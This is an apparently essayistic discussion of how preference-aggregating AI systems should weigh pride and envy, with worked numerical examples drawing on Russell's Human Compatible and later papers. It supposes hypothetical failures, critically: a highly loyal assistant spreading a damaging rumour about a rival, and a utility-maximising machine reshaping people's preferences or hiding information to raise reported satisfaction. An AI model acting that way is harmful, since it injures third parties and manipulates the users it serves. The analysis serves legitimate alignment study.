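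### Dividing ten units between two people

Now suppose that Alice and Bob are the only people, and that Alice compares herself directly with Bob. She gains 0.5 for each unit by which she is ahead of him and loses 0.5 for each unit by which she is behind. Bob makes no comparisons. Their utilities add up to

(1.5*w_A* − 0.5*w_B*) + *w_B* = 1.5*w_A* + 0.5*w_B*.

The machine has ten units of resources to divide, and each person's well-being is the square root of what he or she gets, so each extra unit does less good than the one before. If Alice gets *x* and Bob gets *y*, the machine should move resources to Alice until a little more would do as much for the total in either person's hands:

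1.5/(2√*x*) = 0.5/(2√*y*).

This makes *x* nine times *y*, so Alice gets 9 units and Bob gets 1. If the machine ignored the comparison, each would get 5. The unequal division produces less total well-being (4 instead of about 4.47) but more utility, because Alice enjoys her lead.

The answer also depends on how the machine scales Alice's utility relative to Bob's. Dividing hers by 1.5 changes none of her choices, and it gives her well-being the same weight in her utility as Bob's well-being has in his. The total is then *w_A* + 0.67*w_B*, and the split is about 6.9 to 3.1.

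Relative utilitarianism, as *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) describes it, uses a different scale, on which the difference between each person's best and worst outcomes is 1. If either Alice or Bob could get all ten units, Alice's utility has twice the range of Bob's, so the method halves hers. Both then have a weight of 0.75, and each gets five units. The same thing happens however proud Alice is, because pride also widens the range of her utility.

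A problem with this solution is that its scale depends on which outcomes are possible. Suppose a law guarantees Bob at least 5 of the 10 units. The most he can lose is now small, so the method gives more weight to each unit of loss and allocates him about 8.5 units, although the law was meant to secure him only half.

| How the machine compares utilities | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them as they stand | 9 | 1 |
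| Gives Alice's own well-being a weight of 1 in her utility | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Makes best minus worst equal 1 for each person | 5 | 5 |
| The same, when Bob is sure of at least 5 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

A person's choices can't show which scale is right for their utilities. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of Alice, who would give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick whether she values them at 1 and −1 or at 1,000 and −1,000. The economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow concluded that nobody can compare different people's utilities, but Russell suggests comparing their brain activity and facial expressions, or how long they would wait for something. He suspects that people's scales typically don't differ by very large factors.

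That may be good enough for many decisions, but here a factor of only 1.5 moves about two of the ten units from one person to the other. Better measurements might help. If Alice and Bob reacted equally to a lollipop eaten alone, but Alice reacted 1.5 times as strongly when it put her ahead of him, this would support adding their utilities as they stand. But it would show only how much she enjoys being ahead, not whether Bob should get less because of it.

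### Full weight

Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", someone who gets so much more pleasure from resources than other people do that a utilitarian would have to give him everything. Alice is a small utility monster, except that part of her pleasure comes from Bob having less.

Bob's indifference may also be the result of past disadvantage. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns that preferences are a poor guide to what people deserve because people adapt them to their circumstances. If Bob stopped comparing himself with others because he always came last, then the machine gives him one unit because he is used to having little.

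A machine that gives relative preferences full weight also gives people a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob cares about being ahead, but the machine treats whatever they report as true. The table shows what Alice gets, then what Bob gets.

| | Bob reports 0 | Bob reports 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 0 | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| Alice reports 0.5 | 9, 1 | 5, 5 |

Each person does better by lying, whatever the other does. If both lie, they end up where they would have been if both had told the truth, so lying only keeps each from losing to the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that optimising aggregate preferences is "incentive incompatible", meaning that people can gain by misreporting what they want. A system that infers preferences from behaviour instead of asking is a little harder to fool, but people who know they are being observed can pretend to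 be unhappy.

In a large population, a single liar may meet little resistance. If just one person in a hundred pretends to have an *s* of 1, he gets about four times as much as anyone else, but each of the others loses only about 3 per cent of an equal share, so few of them would find it worth the trouble to expose him.

Whether an AI system helps a user outrank others depends on whose utility it maximises. Suppose Alice asks it to spread a rumour that would lower Bob's well-being by 2 and benefit her only by widening her lead over him. A system that serves only Alice will agree, because her utility rises by 1, but one that maximises the sum of both utilities will refuse, because Bob loses 2, which is more than Alice gains.

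But few people would buy an assistant that was neutral between them and everyone else. *Human Compatible* illustrates this with a robot called Robbie, who tells his hungry owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need him more. Russell concludes that a robot needs some loyalty to its owner, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Suppose Alice's assistant counts her utility *L* times and Bob's once. Bob's well-being then has a weight of 1 − 0.5*L*, which is negative if *L* is more than 2, so an assistant with *L* = 3 would spread the rumour.

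### Little or no weight

On page 231 of *Human Compatible*, Russell considers giving "little or no weight" to pride and envy, as he would to sadism. With no weight, Alice and Bob get 5 units each, and neither can gain by claiming to be envious. With a small weight, Alice can gain by exaggerating. If the machine counts a tenth of her concern for standing, she gets about 5.5 units, but she can get the full 9 by exaggerating that concern tenfold.

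An assistant that ignored Alice's pride would also refuse to spread the rumour just to increase her lead, however loyal it was. It might still spread the rumour to get her a job. If the job is worth 3 to whoever gets it and the assistant counts Alice twice, her gain counts as 6. Bob loses 3 by missing the job and 2 from the rumour, which leaves a surplus of 1. Ignoring envy therefore doesn't stop a loyal assistant from treating rivals unfairly when its user can gain something besides rank.

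*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) proposes a principle that would limit the influence of envy without judging whether it is nasty. If two options differ only in what happens to one person, society should follow that person's preference. Suppose Bob values a car at 2 and a holiday at 1.9, but Alice would lose 0.5 through envy of the car. A machine that added up their utilities would give Bob the holiday, since the car's total is only 1.5, but Mori's principle would give him the car because he prefers it.

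Mori proves that, under certain assumptions, a society that follows this principle must rank all options by a weighted sum of what people want for themselves. Preferences about others can affect only the weights, but Alice got her 9 units through the weights. The sum 1.5*w_A* + 0.5*w_B* has this form, and it would violate the principle only if her pride were strong enough to make Bob's weight zero or negative.

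Mori then proposes choosing the weights by taking the geometric mean of how people weigh each other. If Alice counts herself four times as much as Bob, and Bob counts the two of them equally, Alice gets twice Bob's weight. In the division of ten units, she would get 8. The method assumes that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else, so it can't handle envy, and this example suggests that it rewards selfishness.

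The proof also relies on an assumption that doesn't hold for many envious people. Suppose one coin toss gives Alice and Bob either ten units each or nothing, while another gives ten units to one of them and nothing to the other. Mori assumes that people are indifferent between the two tosses because their own chances are the same in both. Someone whose pride and envy are equally strong would be indifferent, since the pleasure of possibly being ahead offsets the pain of possibly being behind. But someone who hates being behind and takes no pleasure in being ahead would prefer the first toss, where both always get the same amount.

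Designers can't avoid the choice by finding a rule that respects everything. Mori reports that Eden and Piacquadio showed in 2026 that if a rule applies the Pareto principle to people's overall preferences, its results depend almost entirely on their preferences about others. Mori's rule has roughly the opposite effect.

Russell's own reservation, that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, applies especially to their positive forms, self-respect and admiration for others. A machine that gave no weight to these feelings would treat a football league as only a way for players to exercise. If it ran a school, it would keep prizes only if they made pupils work harder or gave spectators enjoyment. People might be no worse off without prizes, but it would be rash to let a machine abolish them to find out.

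### Weight for the interest behind the comparison

An assistant that counts only underlying interests would ask Alice why she wants to be promoted ahead of Bob. If she needs the salary to rent a bigger flat, a job at another firm might do as well. If she wants the promotion because nobody listens to her in meetings, the assistant could help her with that directly. If she only wants to be above Bob, it would give that wish no weight, though it could still help her apply if the job was worth having for other reasons.

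In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain why a list of preferences can't support this approach. Someone might put her career before her relationships out of ambition or because she is giving in to social pressure, and the list would be the same either way. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent the reasons behind people's choices and separate lasting values from fads and addictions. In one example, an assistant realises that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

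They also object that removing distorted preferences requires moral judgements from outside the preferences. That is true, but a machine also needs such judgements to identify interests. Thick models are also mostly theoretical so far, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge.

This approach gives people less reason to exaggerate envy but more reason to disguise it as need. A personal assistant may be better than a tax office at telling envy from need, because it can read Alice's messages and see how she spends her money. Many people would rather put up with some false claims than have a machine check their motives this closely. But the approach does answer part of Russell's worry, because the machine could protect Alice's self-respect, for example by making sure her employer treats her decently, without helping her look down on Bob.

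### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to meet standards suited to its social role rather than to satisfy preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant would follow the norms of a good assistant, and systems with other roles would follow other norms.

Careers advisers already work in roughly this way. An adviser helps a client outdo other applicants without asking whether she envies them, but won't forge a reference or spread rumours about a rival. An assistant that followed the same norm would help Alice with an honest application and refuse to harm Bob, however envious she was and however much loyalty she had paid for, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating her feelings.

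People could still exaggerate when they negotiate the norm. Those who expect to be outranked might claim great distress to get the contest restricted. One person's claim should matter less in making a rule for thousands than in deciding her own share, but organised groups could exaggerate together. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that participatory methods burden the people affected with explaining their values, and depend on the social infrastructure available for doing so. People near the bottom of a ranking may well have the least time and help for this.

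People can also agree because they are overconfident. *Human Compatible* describes two children who disagree about the weather. One wants to go to the cinema and is certain it will rain, and the other wants to go to the beach and is certain it will be sunny. Both are happy with a plan to see a film if it rains and go to the beach if it doesn't. Two job candidates who are each sure of winning might likewise accept a winner-takes-all rule. Their agreement would be better evidence of what they expected than of whether the rule was good for them.

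A norm of honest help doesn't stop races for rank either, such as applicants competing to write better covering letters. Edelman and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its user or operator isn't enough, because the surrounding institutions must also fit people's values. In schools, they note, political pressure to raise test scores can keep voters and parents from discussing whether they want creative or well-rounded citizens. Employers could end the race in covering letters by no longer asking for them. A developer could also limit its assistant's help for all its users, but those who wanted an advantage would switch to a competitor.

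Agreed norms seem the best of these approaches for an assistant that deals with one user at a time, because the assistant doesn't have to infer anyone's motives. They help less with dividing something scarce, because people who negotiate a rule for the ten units still have to decide whether Alice's pride is a reason to give her more, and the norm can only record what they decide.

### Changing what people want

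A machine could also try to make people less envious. *Human Compatible* raises the possibility that this could happen without deliberate effort, because people who deal every day with purely altruistic machines may learn to be more altruistic and less driven by pride and envy.

There are reasons to doubt that a machine's good example would reduce rivalry between people. People compare themselves mostly with those they consider their peers, and a machine with no desires of its own isn't a rival. Russell also thinks children pick up preferences by working out what would explain the behaviour of those around them. A child who watched a machine help her parents outdo the neighbours might conclude that outdoing the neighbours was important.

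*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and overall cooperation rose. This shows that machines can change how people treat each other, but not whether they can make anyone less envious.

Deliberately changing people's preferences is riskier. Russell warns that a machine might gradually mould someone's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and compares this to the way culture and propaganda make people comply with existing power structures. Relative preferences illustrate the danger. Suppose Alice has a well-being of 6 and Bob has 10. She loses 0.5 for each unit she is behind, and he gains 0.5 for each unit he is ahead.

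| | Alice's *w* | Bob's *w* | Alice's *U* | Bob's *U* | Total *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 6 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Machine makes them equal | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Machine removes her envy and doubles his pride | 6 | 10 | 6 | 14 | 20 |

A machine that maximised the total and could change people's feelings would leave Alice where she was, teach her not to mind, and teach Bob to enjoy his position more. Both would report being better off. By this measure, a caste system in which everyone was content would score very highly.

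A machine that gave no weight to pride and envy would have no such motive, which is a good argument for ignoring them. The motive returns if the machine counts the distress envy causes, since soothing Alice is likely to be easier than helping her. A machine could have kept the low-paid staff in the Californian experiment happier by hiding their colleagues' pay, but then anyone the university had underpaid would have been less likely to find out.

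Any useful machine unavoidably changes people's preferences to some extent, because it changes their experiences. *Human Compatible* proposes that machines learn which processes of change people find acceptable, such as travel, debate or time alone to think. Nobody knows in advance how these will change a person. Russell is tempted by the idea of using machines to reduce sadism, pride and envy across society, but recommends "extreme caution".

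Kanwal and Tran set several conditions, including that people endorse the changes on reflection, that the changes have a sound basis in knowledge, and that manipulation is limited. By these standards, an assistant could tell Alice that Bob works every weekend, if this is true and she has overlooked it. It shouldn't quietly remove his good news from her feed. It would be different if she asked it to hide the news because she disliked being envious. Ulysses made a similar request when he told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas.

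Alice's preferences may change with age, so it also matters which ones the system follows. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to their peers, while older people care more about close relationships. If a system planned a girl's life around her wish at sixteen to be the most popular person in her class, it would be optimising for priorities that would soon change.

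### Rank when other goods are cheap

If AI makes most goods cheap, people may care relatively more about positional goods. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which people no longer need to work. Even there, two people couldn't both own the only house on a headland. Russell calculates that giving everyone on Earth a living standard that would be respectable in a rich country would require raising world output almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He expects land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive.

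This doesn't settle what share of their spending people will devote to such things. That depends on how readily they accept other goods instead, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If ordinary goods become ten times as plentiful while the supply of positional goods stays fixed, the ratio of spending on positional goods to spending on ordinary goods is multiplied by

10^(1/*σ* − 1).

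Suppose people start by spending 20 per cent of their money on positional goods.

| *σ* | Share spent on positional goods afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 71% |

Human attention illustrates what *σ* measures. If lonely people are nearly as happy talking to a machine as to a friend, *σ* is high, and cheap machines will reduce the share of income that people spend on human company. If lonely people accept only human company, *σ* is low, and they will bid against each other for the time of the few people everyone wants to know. Similarly, new games and hobbies would give people more ways to gain status, but they would be a poor substitute for wealth to someone who only wanted to be richer than his brother.

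If positional goods took a larger share of spending, people would ask their AI assistants for different things. When a machine can supply ordinary goods to anyone at almost no cost, nobody needs much help to get them, so more of the remaining requests will be for things that one user can have only if another goes without. The larger share wouldn't prove that people had become more envious, since some bidders for a house on a headland may only like the sea.
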